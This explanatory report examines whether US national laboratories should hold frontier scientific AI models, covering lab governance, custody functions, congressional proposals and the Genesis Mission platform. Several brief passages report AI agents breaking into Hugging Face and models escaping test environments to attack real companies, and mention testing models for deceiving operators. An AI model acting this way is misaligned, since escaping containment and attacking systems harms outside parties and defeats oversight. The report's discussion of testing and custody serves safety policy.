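# Government national laboratories as custodians of frontier scientific AI

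## National laboratories and the meaning of custody

Custody of an AI model means holding it and deciding who may query it, for what purpose and under what checks. Private companies have custody of most of the leading models today. Some people would instead place the most capable models for science in public research laboratories, which in the United States are chiefly the 17 national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE). These laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons and run particle accelerators and several of the world's largest supercomputers. Since November 2025 they have also been central to the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme that, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), joins them with industry and universities to apply AI to energy, basic science and national security.

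### Who owns, who employs, who directs

Government employees run only one of the 17 DOE national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to Bureauify's *DOE National Laboratories*. At the other 16, the government owns or controls the site and hires an outside organisation to operate it. This arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Army Corps of Engineers had to build an atomic bomb but lacked the necessary physicists and manufacturing engineers, so it contracted with universities and industrial firms that employed them. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The DOE later inherited it and is still the only federal agency that uses this form of contract, according to its *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025).

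At Los Alamos, in New Mexico, the government owns the land and buildings, but the scientists work for a company called Triad National Security. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists Triad's parents as the Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California and Texas A&M University. Because the scientists are not civil servants, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. Gallo (2026) explains to Congress in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* that this flexibility was a large part of the arrangement's original appeal. The Department of Energy (DOE) can replace a contractor it is unhappy with, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems. The workforce then stays and gets a new employer. An AI model on the laboratory's computers would presumably stay too, although who owns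 it is a separate question of contract and copyright law.

Formally, the DOE chooses the subject areas and objectives and the contractor decides how to do the work, but in practice these roles are hard to separate. The DOE keeps a field office with its own staff at each of the 16 sites and assigns the contractor its programme of work. The contractor's budget is usually a line in the DOE's budget, and each night the Treasury covers the cheques the contractor wrote that day. Even so, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) that these contractors have "substantial autonomy" in their operations and are not simply agents of the government.

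Some of that autonomy exists because contractor employees far outnumber federal staff. The Department of Energy (DOE) reports about 14,000 employees of its own and about 100,000 employees of its operating contractors, who work at laboratories, weapons plants and other sites. Since 2002 the DOE has moved towards having each contractor monitor itself and federal staff assess the results. Contractor employees would therefore apply a federal rule about who may query a dangerous model, and the DOE would often learn of a breach from the contractor's own monitoring.

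People have long disagreed about whether the DOE supervises too little or too much, and Gallo gives both sides. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has had DOE contract management on its list of high-risk areas since the early 1990s, though in 2009 it narrowed the entry to major contracts and projects in nuclear weapons and environmental cleanup. In 2013, by contrast, three think tanks with quite different politics complained that hundreds of site-office staff double-check routine decisions and slow research down. Both complaints can be true, since an office can pre-approve many small purchases and still miss a construction project that is running over budget.

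Under procurement rules, the 16 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers. Such centers may see government and supplier data, including suppliers' proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not. In exchange, they must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use their access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. An AI company might well be more willing to entrust its model to an institution under that rule than to a rival. But the ban on competing does not cover a laboratory's parent organisation, which at Sandia is Honeywell.

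### Open science and weapons work

Ten of the laboratories, including Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, answer to the DOE's Office of Science. The office conducts most of the department's basic research, from nuclear physics to environmental biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Its laboratories host user facilities, which are instruments or computers too expensive for a single university. Outside researchers can win time on them by submitting a proposal. The office also grades each contractor every year. The grade determines the contractor's fee and can add years to the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*.

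Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the DOE. Its work, in the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, is to maintain the nuclear stockpile, to work against the spread of nuclear weapons, to respond to nuclear emergencies and to supply the Navy with reactors and fuel. (Idaho, Savannah River and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, answer to other DOE offices again.)

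Congress deliberately limited the rest of the department's control over the NNSA. Under OpenJurist's *50 USC 2410*, NNSA employees take direction from the Secretary of Energy, acting through the agency's Administrator, and from no other DOE official outside the agency. A parallel clause covers the contractors' staff. On the face of it, the DOE's Under Secretary for Science, who directs the Genesis Mission, cannot give an order to a physicist at Livermore and must go through the Secretary or the NNSA.

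Gallo's figures for federally funded research in fiscal year 2024 sum to about $10.7 billion at the three NNSA weapons laboratories and about $7.9 billion at all ten Office of Science laboratories. Most of the NNSA laboratories' money is for military purposes. Of the $6 billion in the 2026 budget request for Los Alamos, 84 per cent is for nuclear weapons and less than 1 per cent is for the DOE's science programmes, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2026 Congressional Budget Request* (2025). The same advocacy group's *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2026 Congressional Budget Request* (2025) puts the weapons share at Sandia at about two thirds, with another quarter from customers outside the DOE. These categories record which programme pays, so they do not measure how much science goes on at Los Alamos. A materials scientist who studies how plutonium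 ages, for example, can be funded under weapons. The figures are still a fair guide to whose priorities come first there.

The laboratories also differ in secrecy. Most research at the Office of Science laboratories is published openly, while much of the work at the NNSA laboratories involves Restricted Data, nuclear weapons information that the law classifies as soon as it is created.

### Models, weights and answers

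A modern AI model is a very large formula. It takes an input *x*, such as a question or the sequence of a protein, and computes an output *f*(*x*, *w*), where *w* stands for billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer starts with random weights, compares the formula's outputs with known examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. In inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the computer calculates the output for a new input.

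Custody matters because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Training a leading model keeps many thousands of processors busy for weeks or months, while answering one question takes a small number of processors a few seconds or minutes. The trained weights are stored in a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on a drive sold in shops. Whoever copies the file gets far more than a user who can only send questions and read answers. They have the full result of the training and, with suitable hardware, can run the model anywhere. They can also train it a little further so that it no longer refuses the requests its developer taught it to refuse.

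Scientific AI is any AI model that people use to predict, explain or design in science. The term covers narrow tools, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and general language models that a chemist might ask to plan a synthesis. Some scientific AI acts on its own, for instance by ordering reagents or operating a robot. A non-agentic predictor only answers questions about the world, without pursuing goals or taking actions. But its operator can turn such a predictor into an agent with a short program that queries it for the step that would best advance some plan, carries out the step, reports the result and repeats the process.

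A model that only answers questions can still be dangerous, because a correct answer helps whoever asked. A vaccine designer preparing for the next strain of a virus needs to know which changes would let it escape the antibodies people already have, and so does someone who wants to start an epidemic. This harm doesn't depend on the model having bad intentions, and better accuracy makes the problem worse. Turning an answer into a weapon still takes materials, equipment and skill, and how much a given model adds to what a textbook or a colleague could supply needs to be tested case by case. Developers have run such tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) mentions earlier work with Los Alamos to assess the risk that the company's most advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon.

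### Five functions of custody

Splitting custody into five functions is more useful than treating it, as people often do, as something one body either has or lacks.

Holding the weights means storing the file and guarding it against theft. Every other safeguard depends on this one, since a thief with a working copy can ignore the rest. Running the machines means providing the processors, electricity and staff for inference. Whoever runs them can also log what passes through and switch the model off. Admitting users means deciding who gets an account.

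Judging questions and answers is a finer control. A person with a legitimate account may still ask something that nobody should answer, so a filter or a human reviewer has to block the question or withhold the reply. This is probably the hardest of the five to do well. It requires enough scientific knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer and a record of the user's earlier questions, because a patient user can split one alarming question into a dozen that look harmless. Finally, setting the purposes means deciding which fields get time on the model, whether weapons design is among them, and which uses take priority when there is not enough capacity for everyone.

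Suppose a company trains a model that predicts how genetic changes affect a virus's spread. The company first keeps the model to itself, then licenses a copy to an Office of Science laboratory on condition that the company's own filters stay in place. Later, the government moves the model to an NNSA laboratory and closes the services at the company and the Office of Science laboratory. The five functions might then be divided as follows.

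| Function | Company | Office of Science laboratory | NNSA laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The company's security staff | The laboratory, with a second copy at the company | Laboratory staff with security clearances |
| Running the machines | The company, or a cloud provider it pays | The laboratory's open computing centre | The laboratory's classified computing centre |
| Admitting users | The company's sales and compliance staff | A panel that ranks research proposals | Officials who check clearances and the need for access |
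| Judging questions and answers | The company's filters and reviewers | The company's filters, with laboratory biologists for doubtful cases | Laboratory experts in biology and in classification |
| Setting the purposes | The company's management | The Office of Science | The NNSA |

The Office of Science laboratory is the mixed case. The company's filters still screen questions, but they run on machines the company no longer controls and work only while the laboratory leaves them on. There are now two copies of the weights that could be stolen instead of one. The panel that admits users was set up to judge the scientific merit of research proposals, not the intentions of applicants, so a brilliant proposal from someone with bad intentions would do well.

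The NNSA laboratory vets people much more strictly and allows far fewer users. A university virologist without a clearance, for example, loses access to the model altogether, even for harmless vaccine work. An agency whose main business is nuclear weapons now decides what the model is used for. The model's weights have not changed, and it gives the same answer to the same question in all three places.

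Actual agreements can be harder to classify. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a closely related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. These language models reason through intermediate steps before they answer. Los Alamos would run the supercomputer, and researchers from all three NNSA laboratories would share it. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances, which gave the company at least some say in judging proposed uses. OpenAI did not specify who would carry out the review or who would control the copy of the weights at Los Alamos.

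## Who has proposed laboratory custody, and on what grounds

Most people who want public laboratories to have a larger role in advanced AI propose something short of custody. Some want a public body to build a powerful model of its own, which would probably involve custody. Others, including the sponsors of two bills in Congress, want the DOE to test models that companies build and keep. A laboratory could also store a dangerous model that a company made, but none of the main proposals is limited to that. An argument that justifies testing may not justify building or storing a model, because testing requires far less money and authority and leaves the company in control of the model.

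### Building a public model

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies that would build AI systems to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", his term for powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person set those goals. Governments would mostly fund the laboratories, but they would be independent of any government, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

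The network would keep its defensive methods secret, since attackers who could read them would design attacks to evade them. Bengio said in comments to a US advisory committee that the laboratories would resemble academic ones, except that they would do classified research and share it only within the network. Safe by-products, for example in medicine, would go to universities and companies. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computers. The network would therefore have all five functions of custody, although the member governments would agree on its purposes beforehand.

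Bengio wants several laboratories because any single one could fail. If one lost control of a system, the others would have systems of similar strength to oppose it. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the rest could counterbalance it. A "CERN for AI", a single international laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva, would pool the money but lose much of that protection. The DOE laboratories fit his design even less well. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* describes laboratories that are "non-profit and non-governmental", whereas the DOE's work for one government and three of them design its nuclear weapons.

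*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper that Bengio co-wrote, describes a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic predictor that could, among other uses, help researchers build more advanced AI safely. To keep goals from forming, its developers would train it on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world, or would ask it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen next month if nobody ever read the prediction. A model scored on such questions gets no reward for a self-fulfilling forecast. This design could make loss of control less likely, but it doesn't settle who should hold the weights. A company could build a Scientist AI too, and an accurate predictor might still tell a user how to make a virus spread faster.

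The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted a public programme for nearly the opposite reason. In November 2024 its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, by which it meant systems at least as good as people in every domain of thought, according to the news site MeriTalk. The comparison seems to suggest a role for the laboratories, since the original Manhattan Project created Los Alamos. But the commission also stressed partnership with industry, and a programme of this kind could pay companies to do the work and leave all five functions with them. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, found broad interest in Washington in beating China and little in regulating AI companies.

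A few months before the commission's report, the DOE had published a plan for its own laboratories called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). The plan aimed to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with universities and companies (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The laboratories would prepare data from their user facilities for training, build more efficient supercomputers and develop foundation models, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks, such as finding new battery materials. Jennifer Granholm, then Secretary of Energy, based her argument on the supercomputers and research facilities the DOE already had, and did not argue that companies were unsafe custodians.

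Under FASST, the laboratories would presumably have run the machines and held the weights of the models they trained, while the DOE set the purposes. The announcement contained no rules for admitting users or withholding dangerous answers. A bill from the same month would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years for a DOE programme that included evaluating AI risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The findings in the U.S. Congress print of the bill, which lapsed, cite the laboratories' 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers and the NNSA's classified computing.

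### Testing models that companies keep

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing at the DOE. Hawley complained that the risks of big technology companies' products were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of text fragments the model learns from. A model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for every fragment would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments.

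Developers would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights if the Secretary of Energy asked for them. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The DOE would run classified tests for dangers such as the AI deceiving its operators or being used as a weapon by a foreign adversary. Its testers would try to get round the model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers would.

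A developer would have to take part in the tests, but the bill does not let the Secretary block a model that does badly if its developer has cooperated. The bill also sets no rules for how the DOE must guard its copy of the weights or when it must delete them, although the DOE would perform one of the functions of custody for as long as it held the copy. The drafters treated company custody as the normal case, since they defined deployment as giving access outside "the custody of the developer", but they also asked the DOE to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill does not mention the national laboratories. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee on the day the senators introduced it.

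The ATOMIC Act of July 2026, cited here as U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), would give the laboratories a role in testing AI for nuclear risks. It would direct the NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up a testing programme. Developers would give the testers secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect developers' trade secrets. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the bill, which went to the House Science Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Maloy said she chose the laboratories because they already employ the world's leading experts in nuclear security, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026).

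It's hard to see who else could do part of this work. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) includes a model generating Restricted Data in its list of "AI nuclear incidents". A company employee without a clearance can't check whether an answer matches a secret they have never seen. Even so, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio described the programme as research and said it was "not putting guardrails" on AI; lawmakers would discuss those later.

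Both bills target large developers. The ATOMIC Act would apply to those that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to Jacobs's office. This leaves a serious gap for scientific AI, because a university team that trained a specialised model of virus genetics at modest cost would probably fall outside both bills, even if an expert could do more harm with that model than with a general chatbot.

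In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. Most of the proposals in Congress around and after the breach would give the Department of Commerce new powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let a Commerce official license independent assessors and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development in an emergency. Another bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents. Senate negotiators also discussed letting the Secretary send government auditors to test products, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

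There are practical reasons for choosing Commerce. The department already employs AI safety researchers, and Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, chairs the committee that oversees it. Other politicians want a new body. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose approval advanced systems would need before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that Representative Ro Khanna called for an agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, but that there was little sign a deadlocked Congress would pass anything.

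A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released in October 2026 could give the laboratories a larger role. NIST would set the standards, and government and outside testers would check models continuously. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), one of the committee's Democratic aides said that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might handle deception and escape from test environments. The administration has not settled its view. President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to report within 120 days on matters including the government's role in managing advanced AI. None of the members named in Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* comes from the DOE.

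The table shows who would have each function under four of these proposals.

| Function | Bengio's network | FASST | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Independent laboratories | DOE laboratories, presumably | The company, with a copy for the DOE on request | The company |
| Running the machines | Independent laboratories, perhaps on pooled computers | DOE laboratories | The company, and the DOE during tests | The company, with secure access for testers |
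| Admitting users | The network | Not settled | The company | The company |
| Judging questions and answers | The network | Not settled | The company; DOE testers examine samples | The company; laboratory experts examine samples on nuclear matters |
| Setting the purposes | Member governments, by agreement | The DOE | The company | The company |

### Taking a model away from its developer

After the summer's incidents, some commentators asked why companies should own frontier AI systems. Ivo Daalder, who has written about weapons and arms control for decades, points out in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic disclosed that its models had three times broken out of a test environment and attacked real companies, and that it discovered this only when it checked its logs after OpenAI's disclosure. He considers it a double standard to leave AI almost unregulated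 when the head of a leading developer compares it to nuclear material.

The nuclear comparison supports strict control but not, by itself, public ownership. American companies own nuclear power stations under government licence, and even the weapons scientists at Los Alamos work for a private contractor. Someone who accepts the comparison could therefore favour a licensed company, a contractor-operated laboratory or something in between.

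Ackerman explicitly demands nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Nationalisation would change who owns the companies, but the same engineers could go on running the same model in the same data centre. To put the model in laboratory custody, the government would also have to decide where the weights go, who gets an account and who can withhold an answer.

An NNSA laboratory could not easily take custody of a general scientific model under present law. The U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* limits the NNSA's AI spending to its nuclear security missions. Other parts of the DOE may run a lasting AI programme for national security, and may use NNSA resources for it if they cover the full cost and do not interfere with the nuclear work, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026,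 Section 3117*. A model for detecting hidden nuclear tests would probably qualify for NNSA money, but a vaccine model would need other funding.

Locking up the weights also does not prevent imitation. Caprio told the Deseret News, in the article KSL carried, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had asked American models millions of questions and recorded the answers. A developer can train a new model on such answers and reproduce some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. A laboratory could make this harder by limiting how many questions each user may ask, but the limit would also slow honest researchers who need thousands of predictions.

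### The argument and its weak points

The proposals rest on different grounds, but the general argument for laboratory custody can be put like this:

1. Some scientific models will be so dangerous that a theft or a careless custodian could lead to mass harm.
2. Their custodian should be good at keeping secrets, able to recognise dangerous answers, equipped with large computers, answerable to the public and free of any need to profit from the model.
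3. The national laboratories meet these conditions.
4. No company, regulator or new institution would do better overall.

The conclusion is that the laboratories should have custody of those models. The first premise has to be shown for each model. Granholm and Maloy both defended parts of the third premise. But the conclusion also depends on the fourth, because a well-qualified laboratory could still be a worse custodian than a company under strict inspection.

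The laboratories have long experience with secrets, and a later section examines how well they have kept them. But a model is harder to guard than a weapon design because it is useful only while people are asking it questions. Staff can lock a drawing in a safe and show it to a few people, whereas a model for vaccine research might need thousands of users, each able to carry answers away. The laboratories could reply that companies have the same difficulty and more users, which is a fair point when a laboratory's model has few users but a weaker one as the laboratory admits more.

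Weapons expertise is the strongest ground for laboratory custody, at least for nuclear questions. The case is weaker in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in universities, companies and health agencies. Under the ATOMIC Act, laboratory staff would test a model that stays with its developer, so the need for their expertise justifies giving them access but only sometimes justifies moving the weights. Custody adds something when the danger lies in daily use, because an expert who tested the model months earlier can't stop it from giving a dangerous answer.

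The laboratories have large computers, but scientists already use them for other work, and companies spend far more on AI hardware. Public purchasing is also slow. If a laboratory took three years to go from a budget request to a working machine, it would be training on hardware chosen before several newer models came out. This is a very strong objection to having a laboratory build a leading general model. It matters less for storing a model that someone else has trained, or for building a specialised scientific model, which may be small from the start.

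Pay is a similar problem. A laboratory can hardly match what an AI company offers a leading engineer, including shares that might multiply in value. It helps a little that the contractors are free from many federal pay rules, and some people will accept less money to work on science or national security. A laboratory that only stores or tests models also needs fewer such engineers than one that tries to build the best model, but it still needs people who know the model well enough to notice when something has gone wrong with it.

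Bengio argues that investors expect rising revenue, which gives a company reason to prefer a system that acts on its own over a safer one with fewer commercial uses. The DOE's contractors would not have this incentive, because they earn fees for operating laboratories and would not depend on selling access to a model. But Bengio also warns that governments might use AI for military power, for economic advantage over other countries or against political opponents at home, so he would not leave the laboratories under any one government.

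Accountability is harder to judge. Congress can question the Secretary of Energy and cut a laboratory's budget, which is more control than voters have over a private company. But secrecy weakens this control over the most dangerous models, because most members of Congress and nearly all voters could not find out how the laboratory was using them. The NNSA also reports through the Secretary to the President.

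In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer objects to state control altogether. He argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for the government to manage or even own the new technology, in the name of safety, jobs or some other good. That history is a reason for suspicion but not proof that such calls are always wrong, since the government did take ownership of nuclear weapons and few people now regret it. The nuclear comparison in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* is useful mainly as a warning about how much power one person can hold. The President alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can alone make decisions that affect millions of people. Moving a model from the company to the government could replace one such person with another.

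Dividing custody among several bodies would partly protect against abuse, because each could refuse to cooperate in it. A laboratory could hold the weights, an outside panel could admit users, and Congress could set the permitted purposes by statute, much as it has already done with the NNSA's AI funding. This arrangement would be slower, and a determined administration might still bypass it in an emergency.

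A public programme in one country may also push others to start their own. The US-China commission's plan openly called for a race, and Bengio fears that competition between states would make safety a lower priority, as competition between companies does. Defenders of public custody can answer that the race already exists and that governments are better placed to end it. A government that held the leading models could promise a rival that it would stop training larger ones, and inspectors would have only a few known sites to visit. This would work only if the government wanted to stop and the rival believed its promise.

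## How the Genesis Mission platform works

The American Science and Security Platform is a system the DOE is building to let researchers use companies' AI models together with government data and supercomputers. Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, directs the Secretary of Energy to establish and operate it. The Secretary runs the mission inside the DOE, and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads it across the government. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that an executive order cannot provide new money or legal authority, so the mission depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners for much of what it needs.

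### What the order requires

The platform must provide six things, as far as is practicable:

1. computers, both the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, for training models, running them and simulating physical systems;
2. software for AI modelling and analysis, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work;
3. tools for prediction, simulation and design;
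4. foundation models for particular sciences;
5. secure access to datasets, including companies' proprietary data and artificial data from simulations;
6. equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

A chemist looking for a battery material could use the platform to generate candidates with a model, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer and have a robot make and measure them. The measurements could help train the next model.

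The order also sets deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it.

| Deadline | Duty | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send Kratsios at least 20 national science and technology challenges | The DOE published 26 on 12 February |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify the computers available to the mission | None apparent |
| 120 days (24 March) | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add outside datasets securely | None apparent |
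| 240 days (22 July) | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments and manufacturing | None apparent |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | The DOE showed a video on 22 July |
| One year (24 November) | Report to the President | A progress report and a letter, but apparently not the formal report |

Only the 270-day deadline was demonstrably met, and only on a generous reading. After several delays that day, the DOE showed a pre-recorded video to a conference in Washington, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The video probably meets the deadline, because the order requires the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability. In April and May 2026, scientists at Oak Ridge used parts of the platform for a plant experiment, which is better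 evidence of that capability.

The list of challenges was long enough, but its publication (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*) does not show when Kratsios received it. Once he had it, he had 30 days to review it and coordinate an expanded list with other agencies. The expanded list of 33 became public in July. The DOE did not have to publish the internal reviews and plans due at 90, 120 and 240 days, so it may well have completed them on time. In February Darío Gil, the DOE's Under Secretary for Science and the mission's director, said that his teams were already using AI to attack their own systems and test the defences (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). This suggests that work on the security plan had begun, but does not show that it was finished.

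Section 5 of the order sets no deadlines for the rules on partners and users. The Secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for everyone who wants access. The Secretary must also set policies on licensing, trade secrets and ownership, including ownership of inventions from AI-directed experiments.

So far the Department of Energy (DOE) has relied heavily on existing rules. Its guidance tells project teams to follow their home institutions' procedures for disclosing inventions, copyrights and data. Companies must manufacture products based on those inventions substantially in the United States unless the DOE grants a waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The DOE also intends to integrate the teams' models, workflows and data into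 the wider mission, according to EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *New RFA Genesis Mission Transforming Science and Energy with AI*. A university could therefore own an invention while the model used to develop it became part of a federal platform.

The annual report has to cover the platform's status, its integration across laboratories, its users, its research results, its partnerships and any further authority the DOE needs. It does not have to cover security incidents or dangerous queries. The report goes to the President through Kratsios and the budget director, and the order does not require the DOE to publish it. Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* reports that in November 2026 Gil's office released a progress report for the mission's first anniversary and Gil wrote an open letter to colleagues. Neither seems to be the annual report, which does not appear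 to be public.

### The parts built so far

Researchers reach the platform mainly through the American Science Cloud, which links computers, data and models at different laboratories. According to slides from the American Science Cloud (2025), the project started on 1 October 2025, before the order, with funding for 12 months. In December 2025 the DOE announced $320 million for the cloud and related AI programmes. Most of this money came from the department's regular annual appropriations, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*.

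The American Science Cloud's leadership includes an industry council and a council of laboratory scientists, according to its *AmSC January Webinar Part2 Slides*. The industry council's members include Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell technology the cloud uses. It isn't clear how much either council can decide.

In September 2026, the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* limited access to approved teams with Phase I awards, the smaller of the mission's two kinds of project grant. These requirements are stricter than the DOE's description in the July video, which told researchers: "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." The same FAQ page lists automated workflows, data discovery and model evaluations among the features the cloud's Model Access Gateway provides, but the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* lists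 all three as planned and not yet active.

Funding for the cloud also supports ModCon, a consortium for developing AI models, trial projects to prepare data, and small teams that build models for particular disciplines, according to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026). The funding law requires the DOE to start work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering and offer them to scientists through the cloud, as *Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* (2025) describes. "Self-improving" could mean anything from a model that staff regularly retrain on new data to one that helps design its successor.

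The first public release from ModCon and the cloud was Genesis Agent Skills, a collection of technical guidance that helps researchers use AI coding assistants, and ten laboratories contributed to it (Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*). None was an NNSA laboratory.

Preparing data for sharing is slow work, because a model can learn little from measurements if nobody recorded the units, the instrument settings or which runs failed. Gil said in November that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to a common standard but that a huge amount of effort remained, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. He also said that many scientific instruments still needed upgrading. The public evidence on robotic laboratories comes mostly from single sites, such as the plant laboratory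 at Oak Ridge.

### A plant experiment on the platform

Staff at Oak Ridge used the platform in a 40-day experiment on how 360 pennycress plants of different genetic types responded to nickel in the soil. In *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*, Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and the system they built for it.

A conveyor carried the plants past five imaging stations day and night, and every hour a server converted the new images into a form that a model could read. A file-transfer service then sent them to Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Frontier ran an image model that the team had adapted to mark the pixels belonging to each plant. A catalogue on the platform held numbered versions of the model's weights, and Frontier downloaded a copy whenever it did not already have one. Ordinary software then calculated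 traits such as leaf area and height, and the measurements went into a shared data store.

A biologist could then type a question into a chat window. An AI agent on the platform's cloud servers used a language model to turn the question into a short program, ran the program on the stored measurements, and returned the answer and the code. This took three to ten seconds. If the measurements did not exist yet, the agent drew up a plan and asked the biologist to confirm it before sending a job to Frontier. A job for eight plants took about five minutes, or up to two hours when other users had filled the queue.

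The agent could reach language models only through the Model Access Gateway. The gateway holds the credentials, limits how much each project may use and lets staff replace one model with another without rewriting the agent. Every request passes through it, so it is also a convenient place to keep records. Another service, Flowcept, recorded the prompts, replies, code and jobs on Frontier, and added less than 1 per cent to the running time. Scientists could look up which version of the image model had produced a result. Rosendo and colleagues do not describe any screening for dangerous questions, though a study of leaf area would have little need for it.

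The biologists got rankings, graphs and written reports while the plants were still growing. In one sample exchange, a biologist asked on 3 May which plants had lost more than 30 per cent of their leaf area that day. The agent found five and suggested that the watering had failed. Technicians watered them, and four had recovered by late the next morning. Under the old procedure, the scientists would have analysed the images only after the experiment ended.

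A biologist still had to check the agent's answers, as another exchange shows. The agent listed the five plants with the largest leaf area and described the first, which had grown in soil with nickel, as "well above the control plants". But the two control plants on the list, which had received no nickel, had only about 2 and 3 per cent less leaf area. A list of the largest plants is also poor evidence of nickel tolerance, since some genetic types may grow larger than others anyway. A better test would compare plants of the same type with and without nickel.

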